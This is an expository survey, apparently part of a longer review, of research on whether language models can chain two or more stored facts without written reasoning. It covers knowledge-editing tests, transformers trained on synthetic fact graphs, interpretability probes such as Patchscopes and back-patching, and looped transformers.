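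*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) built a test from this idea. The researchers took chains of two to four triples from Wikidata, kept those whose facts the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could recall, and changed one or more triples in each. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. A model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Each question is worded in three ways, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

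They compared ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with three specialised methods. ROME calculates a change to a single layer that makes the subject produce the new object, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and MEND uses a second network to produce the changes. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
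|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models could usually recite the new fact but rarely use it. Written reasoning helped much less than in the experiments with invented couples. GPT-J is an old model that gained nothing from written reasoning even before editing, so the difference may be due more to the model than to the edits. Zhong and colleagues also tested MeLLo, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It keeps the edits in a searchable list, has the model split each question into single hops, and checks each intermediate answer against the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J scored 38.9%, though this fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 cases at once.

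The position of the edited fact in the chain makes a large difference. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME to different layers of GPT-J and scored the model on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning.

| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
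| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

A first-hop fact works better in an early layer and a second-hop fact in a late one, as expected if the network has to retrieve them in that order. *CaKE* (2025) lists ROME and MEMIT among the methods that edit early layers, and describes IFMET, which edits both early and late layers to improve multi-hop answers. He, Chen and colleagues put a copy of the fact in each of six layers, which raised the average of the two columns from 16.1% to 31.6%.

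All of that gain came from questions in which the edited fact is the second hop. The correct answer to these is the newly written object, which the edited models tended to produce whatever they were asked. With six copies, accuracy on the unedited first hop of these chains fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. On a separate test of similar facts that the edit should not have changed, the score fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. Some of the extra correct answers may therefore come from models repeating the new object.

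*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) finds the same divide in three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3. After ordinary fine-tuning, they answered 81–89% of two-hop questions correctly when the answer was the new object. Repeating the new object could have helped here too. After the edit, Qwen2.5 retained only 42% of the facts it had known about other subjects with the same relation.

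The models answered only 30% of questions correctly when the first step used the edited fact and the next used a fact they already knew. They had answered 51–54% of these questions correctly before the edit, and they recalled 97–100% of the new facts after it. Accuracy was 27–34% with the approach of *CaKE*, which adds training on practice questions that another language model writes for each edit.

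Shi traces the failure to the bridge. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan and the question asks for the head of state of that person's country. The fine-tuned model can output "Japan", but in the layers that the second step depends on, its internal state usually stays closer to the old country. Shi replaced that state with the one the original model has when it processes the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, which directly supports the idea that a bridge learned as an output may not work as an input.

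Shi's repair, called LEGIBLE, builds this match into training with an extra loss term:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state on reading "Japan". A further term stops the edit from changing other people's countries. With no multi-hop training examples, the three models correctly answered 62–71% of the questions with an edited first hop, a higher share than with their original facts. Balesni and colleagues' two extra losses reached only 15–30% in the same test. Those losses also act on the bridge, but they train the model towards the word rather than the model's state after reading it.

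The repair works only if the model already knows the bridge entity. There is no earlier reading of Hay to copy, so LEGIBLE doesn't directly solve the case where both facts are invented.

Edits also differ in how far they spread. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares five editing methods and finds that, for most of them, a change reaches related facts more often when pretraining had already linked those facts in the weights. Damage is more common when many facts that should stay the same lie close to the edited one. These are correlations, so the links may not cause an edit to spread.

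### Inferring triples that are missing from the training data

In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained two sizes of LLaMA-2 and two of T5 on a far larger set of 46 million Wikidata triples, one triple at a time. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reached a recall score of about 82%, which includes partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one.

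The models were then asked for triples that were missing from the data but followed from two that were present, according to one of eight rules. One rule derives a person's country of birth from the place of birth and the country that place is in, and another derives a grandfather from two "father" triples. Training on single triples improved the answers to these 1,200 questions up to a point, after which the models kept memorising triples without getting better at inferring new ones. They made little progress on reversed facts, such as finding a person's child from a triple that names the child's father.

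Applying such a rule differs from answering a two-hop question. The question "In which country is Anna's place of birth?" contains both relations, and the model has to follow them in order. The input in the rule test is "Subject: Anna. Relation: country of birth. Object:", which doesn't give the two relations separately. To answer by chaining, the model has to treat "country of birth" as the two relations combined.

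Shortcuts are possible too, since Anna's surname or citizenship may suggest the country. He, Wang and Wang required both supporting triples to be in the training data and the conclusion to be absent, but this doesn't rule out such guesses. They also questioned the original models in ordinary English and the trained ones in the triple format, so part of the early improvement may come from the change in format. The study shows that training on single triples helps a model fill in some missing ones, but it is weak evidence that the model chains facts together.

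The ceiling may exist because a model can recall some facts without being able to build on them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call such facts inert. They fine-tuned models on invented relations with a hidden rule, such as that all places on the same continent have the same emblem animal. A model that learns that the emblem of Paris is a crab should then infer that Munich's is too, without being told that continents matter.

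Across 11 models and 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, here "Europe", from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Memorising more triples may therefore add little if the model stores them in a form that new learning can't use.

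## Models trained from scratch on controlled facts

Fine-tuning adds new facts to a model already trained on an unknown amount of text about other subjects. Balesni and colleagues invented Nadia and chose her favourite programming language, but they could not control what Llama 3 had already learned about Scala, so they could not tell why the second step sometimes worked. Other researchers avoid this problem by starting from random weights and writing every training example themselves. They know which facts appeared together in training, and they can test whether one kind of example matters by removing it and retraining.

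In the usual design, a program links invented entities at random, so general knowledge doesn't help in guessing an answer. A network trains on every triple and on a sample of two-hop questions with their answers. Researchers then test it separately on new questions about facts used in the two-hop training questions and on questions about facts it saw only as single triples.

### Late success on exposed facts and none on unexposed facts

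Many later experiments build on one by Wang and colleagues. Their main graph has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 outgoing arrows, each with a different relation and leading to a random entity. This makes 40,000 triples, of which 5% are unexposed. An eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer received a subject and two relations and had to produce the final entity. Only that entity counted towards the loss.

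They describe each training set by a ratio:

φ = two-hop training questions ÷ exposed triples

In the main run φ was 7.2, which is about 274,000 questions, or 38% of the two-hop chains that the exposed triples can form.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly. Its accuracy on new questions about exposed facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then, so it had mostly memorised. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy on unexposed facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

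A higher ratio made the improvement come sooner. With φ at 18, the network answered 96.7% of new questions about exposed facts before it had finished fitting its training data. But at that ratio the training set includes about 95% of the possible chains, which leaves few new ones to infer. The size of the graph mattered much less. When Wang and colleagues added entities but kept φ at 9, the improvement came after about the same number of passes through the data. Larger networks needed fewer steps, and training with two-token entity names took more, but the basic pattern did not change.

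### A circuit with one hop in each half of the network

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out what the network had learned. The logit lens takes an internal state, the list of numbers at some point inside the network, and converts it to a token as if it had come from the last layer. The token shows which entity or relation the state most resembles. Causal tracing replaces one of these states with the state from a slightly different question to test whether the answer changes.

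In the film example, the circuit receives the input "Violet Tendencies", "director", "place of birth". At the position of "director", the lower layers look up the film's director, and by layer 5 the internal state there represents Casper Andreas. At the position of "place of birth", the lower layers only pass the relation to the upper layers, which then combine it with Andreas to retrieve his birthplace, Sweden.

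The first half of this circuit formed long before the network could answer new questions. The logit lens already showed the bridge entity at layer 5 when the network had only just fitted its training data. Over the long training that followed, this state increasingly influenced the final answer. Apparently, the network had at first connected each training question directly to its answer and was now building the second lookup in its upper layers.

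Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each method has to store. With the ratio φ at 7.2, a memorising network has to store about 314,000 items, but a chaining network has to store at most 80,000. Their training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero and so favours the method that stores less. This also explains the effect of φ, because each extra training question adds to what a memorising network has to store. Stronger weight decay made the switch happen sooner, as expected from this explanation.

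The circuit also explains the failure on unexposed facts. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so those layers need their own copy of the fact. Training encourages that copy only if the fact serves as the second hop in some training question, so an unexposed fact stays only in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues checked the layer-5 states for questions about unexposed facts and found the right bridge and the right second relation in both places, so the second hop was missing only the fact itself.

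They tested this explanation with a task that needs two facts but no chain. The network learned a value such as age for each of 1,000 entities, then had to identify the younger of two entities. It again improved late in training, but it also succeeded with facts that had not appeared in any comparison during training. The network can look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so it needs to store each age only once. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers far more reliably than they could use the sum to recall another fact.

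If the missing copy is the cause, a network that can use the same facts at both stages should do better. Wang and colleagues had some success on unexposed facts when the network's lower and upper halves shared weights. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) later got an ordinary network to combine unexposed facts by changing how the training data presented single facts.

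### Why only the first hop can be unexposed

Wang and colleagues' harder questions had two unexposed hops. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar graph but also tested questions with one exposed and one unexposed fact. The network first memorised the training data, then learned to answer new questions about exposed facts. After much more training, it also began to answer questions with an unexposed first hop and an exposed second hop, but it never learned to answer questions with an unexposed second hop.

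They then tested whether a fact has to appear as a second hop in training for the network to use it as one. They chose some triples and removed every training question that used them as second hops, but kept questions that used them as first hops. The network consistently failed new questions that needed these triples as second hops, while its performance on other questions did not change. In a related test, the more often a triple had been a second hop in training, the earlier the network could answer new questions that used it that way.

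The first hop is easier because a transformer reads from left to right. Its internal state after "Violet Tendencies" and "director" can't depend on what follows, so it is the same for a single fact and for the start of a two-hop question. Training on the single fact therefore directly shapes the state that the two-hop question needs. The second hop has no such overlap, because the network reads Andreas as a token in "Casper Andreas, place of birth" but has to work from its own internal state for him in the two-hop question.

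Finding the bridge was not enough to answer new questions, however. In the memorising phase, the network could answer hardly any of them, even though Ye and colleagues could already read the correct bridge from its internal state for 92% of exposed first hops. Later, the states for the same bridge became more alike and formed clusters. In the film example, the state for Andreas reached through *Violet Tendencies* would come to resemble the one reached through *A Four Letter Word*. States reached through unexposed facts joined these clusters last, when the network began to answer questions that started with those facts.

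This success with unexposed first hops appeared when 80% of the triples were exposed, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also disappeared when the researchers removed the single-fact versions of the exposed triples. Ye and colleagues call it "illusory" because they attribute it to the overlap between the two formats rather than to a general ability to chain. That seems too harsh, since the network answers correctly for pairs of facts it has never seen together. The result also resembles the experiment with Nadia, where a newly learned first fact could sometimes lead to a familiar second one.

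Ye and colleagues trained one version of the network on two-hop questions alone, and it still learned to answer new questions by combining the same facts. It learned this much sooner when the training data also included the single triples.

### Longer chains need more examples

Yao and colleagues extended the design to three and four hops. They divided their invented people into five levels and linked each person to people one level up, through relations such as "teacher" or "instructor". Every question starts with someone at the lowest level. Their larger graph has 500 people and 20 relations, and their smaller one has 250 people and 10 relations. They trained GPT-2 Small on all the single facts and a random sample of questions, then tested it on other questions about the same facts, so all facts in these tests are exposed. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they computed the loss on every token.

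They first trained on a fixed number of two-hop questions and then increased the number for longer chains until the network scored above 80%.

| Graph | Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Smaller | 3 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller | 4 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger | 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Larger | 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger | 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

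Accuracy rose abruptly with more training data. On the larger graph, the network answered 6% of four-hop questions correctly after training on a million of them and 100% after training on two million. Pretrained and larger versions of GPT-2 needed similar amounts of data.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. But they tested only three chain lengths on two graphs and did not look for the smallest sufficient number of two-hop questions, so the evidence for an exact growth rate is weak. The share of possible questions used in training also falls as the chains get longer, so the network memorises a smaller part of what it can answer. The number of examples needed still rises steeply. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000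 examples. This suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 20² = 400 for two hops and 20⁴ = 160,000 for four.

Training on shorter questions first can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. Yao and colleagues trained one network on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. With this curriculum, the network reached a perfect score using 100,000 four-hop questions. Even counting the 132,000 shorter questions, it needed only about an eighth as many examples as before. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start helped very little. The curriculum lets the network learn the early lookups before adding later ones, whereas without it the lookups for the first three steps all emerged at about the same time.

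### Longer chains also need more layers

The questions in these experiments put the relations before the name, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The network can't look anything up until it reaches "Jennifer", and it does nearly all the chaining at the last token before the answer. Yao and colleagues swapped internal states between questions and found that the first bridge had its main effect in the first layer and the second in the second and third layers. Later bridges mattered in deeper layers.

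They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of layers must eventually grow with the number of hops:

L ≥ k ÷ (8 · p · d · H)

L is the number of layers and k is the number of hops. Each internal state consists of d numbers of p bits each, and each layer has H attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens.

The proof limits how much information about the relations can reach the last four tokens (the name, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon). The network reads the relations before the name, so what it computes from them is the same for every name. The last four tokens can use this computation only through the attention heads. If the positions these heads attend to do not depend on the name, the four tokens receive at most 4 · L · H vectors, or 4 · L · H · d · p bits. Those bits must be enough to give the right answer for every possible name, so they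 must distinguish all the mappings from names to answers that the relations can produce.

The last step is to show that there can be very many such mappings. Suppose one relation moves each person one place round a circle, and another removes whoever is at a particular place and leaves everyone else in place. Different sequences of these two relations remove different people. If the world has at least k + 2 entities, k hops can produce at least (3/2)ᵏ different mappings. Distinguishing them takes at least k · log₂(3/2) bits, which is more than k/2, so the bound follows.

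In practice the bound is very weak. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 numbers per state, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains with more hops than that. The bound shows that no fixed network can handle chains of every length, but it does not explain why four hops should be difficult. The proof also does not establish whether the bound holds when the heads can attend to different positions for different names.

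The experiments on depth provide more evidence about short chains. Yao and colleagues trained networks with two to five layers on the smaller graph, using as much data as had been enough for the full 12-layer network.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

In these small networks, each extra hop needs about one more layer. Large language models have dozens of layers, but they also need those layers to interpret the question and do other language processing.

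### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim and colleagues tested whether the same limits apply to facts written as ordinary sentences. Each of their 100,000 invented people has a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer, work city, one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into an exposed and an unexposed group of 50,000 each. Everyone's friend and enemy belong to the same group, and every two-hop question goes through one of them.

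Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on biographies of all 100,000 people and on various kinds of extra text about some of them (the exposed group). They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

A model trained on the biographies alone scored 97% on single facts and about 1% on two-hop questions, and fine-tuning on two-hop questions did not close the gap. Training only a small number of added weights raised accuracy on the exposed group to just 8%. Retraining all the weights raised it to 99%, but the model lost almost all its single facts about the unexposed group. Models with up to 774 million parameters did no better on unexposed people than the 124-million-parameter model.

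The extra text could leave out the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", or name it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". Karmim and colleagues wrote these facts as sentences, as labelled triples, or as both, which gave nine kinds of extra text. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning for two groups: exposed people who were not in the fine-tuning data, and unexposed people.

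| Extra text about exposed people | Two hops, exposed | Two hops, unexposed | One hop, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences naming the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples without the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples naming the bridge | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples, with and without the bridge | 69% | 1% | 48% |
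| Sentences, with and without the bridge | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of these formats | 71% | 1% | 80% |

No kind of extra text helped the network answer two-hop questions about unexposed people. A version built like Llama 3 gave the same result.

Naming the bridge fails because it turns the second step into ordinary recall. After "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in", the network can predict "Ashford" from Delia Crane's name alone, which it has already learned to do from her biography. When the sentence leaves out her name, the network has to get from Marcus to Ashford without it. That sentence also closely matches the test question. Karmim and colleagues give a similar explanation, and add that naming the bridge seems to help when the network is also trained on text that leaves it out.

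The 76% for exposed people may not be due to chaining. The extra text comes from the whole exposed group, and Karmim and colleagues do not say that they excluded the people later used for testing. The text may therefore have stated where Marcus's friend was born, and the network may have memorised that as one more fact about Marcus. Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% in every condition. And when the best network answered both single-hop parts correctly, it got only 60% of the combined questions right, below its overall 76%. A network that chained facts should do better when it can answer both parts. The 60% and 76% may come from slightly different tests, since the paper's separate scores for each attribute do not match its overall one-hop score either. Still, Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text probably teaches associations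 about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

The extra text also reduced recall of single facts about unexposed people, from 97% to as little as 37%. Karmim and colleagues think this is because biographies made up only 30% of each training batch once they added the two-hop text. That can't be the whole explanation, because sentences in the same proportion reduced recall much less than triples did. In the Llama-style network, triples naming the bridge reduced recall to 44%, but triples without it caused no loss. The names of friends and enemies were especially hard to retain. In the best condition for two-hop questions, recall of these names fell from about 86% to 60%, probably because the network has to pick one name out of 100,000.

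### How large a network a graph needs

Adding parameters did not help Karmim and colleagues' networks, but a network can also be too small to make inferences from a graph. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sufficient size in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained networks only on single triples and tested them, as in the LLaMA-2 experiment with Wikidata triples, on missing triples that follow from the others by a rule. The networks chose each answer from ten options.

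Wang, Tan and colleagues began with FB15K-237, a real graph of 310,116 triples. Larger networks always fitted the training triples better, but after long training, the loss on missing triples was lowest at a medium size and rose again for larger networks because they overfitted. Large networks could do just as well if training stopped early enough, so the researchers define the optimal size as the smallest that reaches the best possible loss.

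On artificial graphs, the optimal size rose with the number of entities, relations and triples, but hardly changed with the number of rules. They combined these effects into a single measure, graph search entropy:

H(G) = Nₑ × (log λ + Hʳ)

Nₑ is the number of entities. The part in brackets measures how hard it is to predict each step of the most unpredictable random walk the graph allows. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links between entities, and is roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each step. Hʳ is the uncertainty about which relation the next step will follow.

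For a graph with 500 entities and 10 arrows from each, λ is 10, which gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If each entity's 10 arrows all have different relations, Hʳ is also 3.3 bits, and the graph search entropy is about 3,300 bits. Wang, Tan and colleagues found that each additional bit raised the optimal model size by about 124 parameters. At that rate, the optimal size for this graph would be about 410,000 parameters.

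The measure accounted for 85% of the variation in optimal model size across the artificial graphs and gave a size close to the optimum for FB15K-237. The result is equivalent to 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with earlier estimates of 2 bits per parameter for storing facts. The first figure measures the unpredictability of a walk and the second measures stored information, so the gap does not mean that reasoning needs 250 times as many parameters as memorising.

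The test may also overstate how well the networks follow rules. The nine wrong answers are random entities, so a network could reject many of them because they are the wrong type for the relation. The networks are also never given a two-hop question, so this study can't show how much capacity is needed to answer one.

### From toy graphs to ordinary text

These experiments repeat their facts far more often than ordinary training does. Wang and colleagues' network needed roughly 1,100 passes over its data before it answered nearly all new questions about exposed facts, and Karmim and colleagues trained their networks on each biography about 650 times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. Combined facts are also unusually common in the artificial data. They made up 70% of the data in most of Karmim and colleagues' training mixtures, and Wang and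 colleagues used about seven two-hop questions for every exposed triple. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for large models' training text.

The artificial worlds are also too regular to test some ways a large model might succeed. In a random graph, knowing about one entity gives no information about another. Real towns have a lot in common, so a model that has often used well-known towns as bridges might treat an obscure one the same way. Exposure in real text also varies in degree, because a fact may appear beside a related one in a long article without any sentence combining them. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such articles could replace explicit two-hop examples. The zero result for unexposed facts therefore can't be extrapolated to large models, and Ye and colleagues describe their findings as only preliminary guidance on how such models reason.

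Allen-Zhu took the opposite approach and combined ordinary training text with a controlled test. The study's 64 networks have 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. The test gives them facts about birth years in the prompt, and they can barely combine two facts even though they don't have to recall either. Using cities, colleges or full birth dates instead of birth years made no difference. Because the facts are in the prompt, the test doesn't show whether the networks can find a second fact in their weights.

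Much smaller networks can learn a similar skill from suitable data. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu cites, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow chains stated in its input almost perfectly when trained on artificial examples of the task. Ordinary web text apparently contains too few examples of this kind of reasoning for the skill to develop early. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples well before a model has trained on a trillion tokens, so that it learns to combine facts while still acquiring them. The study does not test this advice, because all 64 networks trained on the same kind of text without such additions, and the largest cost about $100,000 each.

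## Where the second hop fails inside the network, and whether reusing layers repairs it

Wang and colleagues traced their small networks' failure on unexposed facts to the upper layers, which had no copy of the second fact. Large pretrained models might fail for the same reason. Researchers can rarely afford to retrain such a model with one kind of example removed, but they can read its internal states while it processes a question and change those states to see whether the answer changes.

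### Reading and moving internal states

Activation patching copies an internal state to another place in the network, or into another run, and lets the computation continue from there. If the output changes, it depended on something in that state. Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing.

Copying a state can also show what it represents. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called Patchscopes for this, because the logit lens gives only a single token and often misses entities in the early layers. Patchscopes uses a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. It replaces the placeholder's state with the copied one, and the model continues the list. If the model then names and describes John Lennon, the copied state represented him.

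Either method can miss an entity present in a form it doesn't detect, or detect an entity that has no influence on the answer.

### One question, layer by layer

Biran and colleagues made 82,020 questions from Wikidata, written as unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they dropped the questions it could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still produced "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong although it had memorised both facts.

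Most of the computation happens at two tokens. The text up to "Imagine" contains everything needed for the first hop, and the state at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon in the early layers. The middle layers carry this information to the last token, "is", where the state comes to represent Ono in later layers.

To check the middle step, the researchers blocked the last token from using the state at "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. This test, combined with two ways of reading the states, detected relevant information moving between the tokens in 71–97% of questions, depending on the model.

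The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes could first read each entity, for four of the six models.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge, correct questions | Bridge, failed questions | Answer, correct questions | Answer, failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
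| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

On average, the bridge comes before the answer in every model. These averages exclude questions where Patchscopes never found the entity, and it found the bridge in only 41–78% of cases.

Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail multi-hop questions because they identify the bridge too late. By the time information about Lennon reaches the last token, the computation may already have passed the layers that hold the fact about his wife. The bridge appeared later in failed questions than in correctly answered ones for four of the six models, including Llama 3, and slightly earlier for the other two.

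### Sending a state back to an earlier layer

The researchers tested the explanation with a technique they call back-patching. They run the model on the question once and record a token's state at some layer. They then run the same question again and insert that state at the same token in an earlier layer, so the layers in between process it a second time. This adds no outside information and changes no weights.

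For 32% to 66% of each model's failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, moving the state at the starting entity corrected 39% of the failed questions, and moving the state at the last token corrected 47%.

These figures are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has nearly 500 such pairs, so some of the right answers may be luck. Choosing the pair also requires knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, and they expect written reasoning to work far better. Still, the result suggests that the model could have answered many of the failed questions with another pass through some of its layers.

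### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that models often don't follow this order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a test set for knowledge editing. On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first of the three bridges at layer 5.6. This could not happen if the network worked strictly through the chain.

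Individual questions vary a good deal around these averages. Among those for which both the first bridge and the answer were readable in Llama 3, the answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers at the last token recall entities that fit the question as a whole, including possible answers, without going through the bridges, and that later layers select among them. To measure the influence of this early recall, they replaced single states with states from a run in which they had added noise to the starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, so an answer that can be read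 from early layers may not matter much in the stronger model.

The reversal is also less certain than the four-hop averages suggest. Patchscopes is unreliable in early layers, where the model may write the name of a country or city at random. When the researchers filtered out the outputs least related to the question, the answer's lead over the first bridge in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with another. GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly, and its averages for these showed no reversal.

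Shortcuts are another possible cause. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the starting entity, whereas Liu and colleagues selected theirs by whether the model got the combination and all its parts right. We would expect a shortcut to make the answer appear before the bridge, and Liu and colleagues describe shortcuts as cases in which early recall decides the answer. Their results are good evidence that models have more than one route to an answer, but don't show how a model combines two facts when no shortcut exists.

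The two explanations also differ on why back-patching works. Moving a late state to an early layer may give the second hop more layers to finish in, or it may simply make the answer easier to recall at that early layer. Both readings fit the questions that back-patching fixes. A more direct test of the storage explanation is to build a network that can use all its facts at every stage.

### Running the same layers more than once

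Wang and colleagues had some success on unexposed facts when they shared weights between the two halves of their network, in effect running the same layers twice. A looped transformer does this by design. It sends every state back through the layers, whereas back-patching sends back only one, and training adjusts its weights for this reuse.

An ordinary eight-layer transformer has eight sets of weights and uses each once. A looped transformer might have four layers and run through them twice. It starts with the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, and feeds the output of each loop into the next:

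h⁽⁰⁾ = embeddings of the input tokens

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, …, R − 1

Here f is the whole stack of layers and R is the number of loops. The network predicts from the last state, h⁽ᴿ⁾.

In the film example, the first loop processes *Violet Tendencies* and "director", and the resulting state represents Casper Andreas. In the second loop, the same layers receive that state together with "place of birth". Training on the single triple has already stored the fact that Andreas was born in Sweden in these layers, so the model should not need another copy of it for the second hop.

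Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, traces the idea of reusing layers to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and describes a recent example, Nanbeige4.2-3B. This open model runs its 22 layers twice, which gives 44 steps of processing. It needs about half as much memory for layer weights as a model with 44 separate layers, but nearly as much computation. It also needs just as much memory for stored results from earlier tokens, because each loop keeps its own. Its developers found that a third loop improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

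Looping doesn't let a network store more facts. Raschka summarises experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed the amount of stored information but improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

### Unexposed facts and chains of up to 24 hops

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' main experiment with looped networks. These had four layers and one, two, four or eight loops. With one loop, which makes the network an ordinary transformer, accuracy on unexposed facts stayed at zero. Accuracy also stayed at zero for an ordinary eight-layer network, which used as much computation as two loops of the four-layer one.

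Looped networks learned to combine unexposed facts after about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with two loops and about 2,000 with four. They first memorised the training examples, then learned to answer new questions about exposed facts, and much later combined unexposed ones. The logit lens showed matching changes inside the network. During memorisation, the network produced answers without a readable bridge. The bridge then became readable, but the network could not use an unexposed fact for the second hop until the last stage.

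The researchers also tried much longer chains on a smaller graph of 200 entities and 2,000 triples. They added chains one hop longer only after the network reached 95% on the current length. All the facts were exposed, so this test measures how far a network can extend a chain, not whether it can use facts it has only seen alone.

| Loops during training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain answered with more loops at test time |
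|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

The network with eight loops answered questions eight hops longer than any in its training data. Part of its advantage over the six-loop network came from training on longer chains. When both trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the eight-loop network reached 19 hops and the six-loop network reached 14. A third network, which used a random number of loops between two and eight for each batch, also reached 19.

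That network needed over 1.3 million weight updates to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to learn chains of up to 19. This suggests that the hard part was learning to repeat a lookup, and that the network could then apply the same procedure to longer chains.

Extra looping helps only up to a point. As the loops continue, the right answer's lead over its strongest rival grows, peaks and then shrinks, an effect Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. It sets in sooner in networks trained with a fixed number of loops, and the lead starts out smaller for longer chains. The researchers let the network stop once its prediction was stable and confident, which matched the number of loops more closely to the length of the chain.

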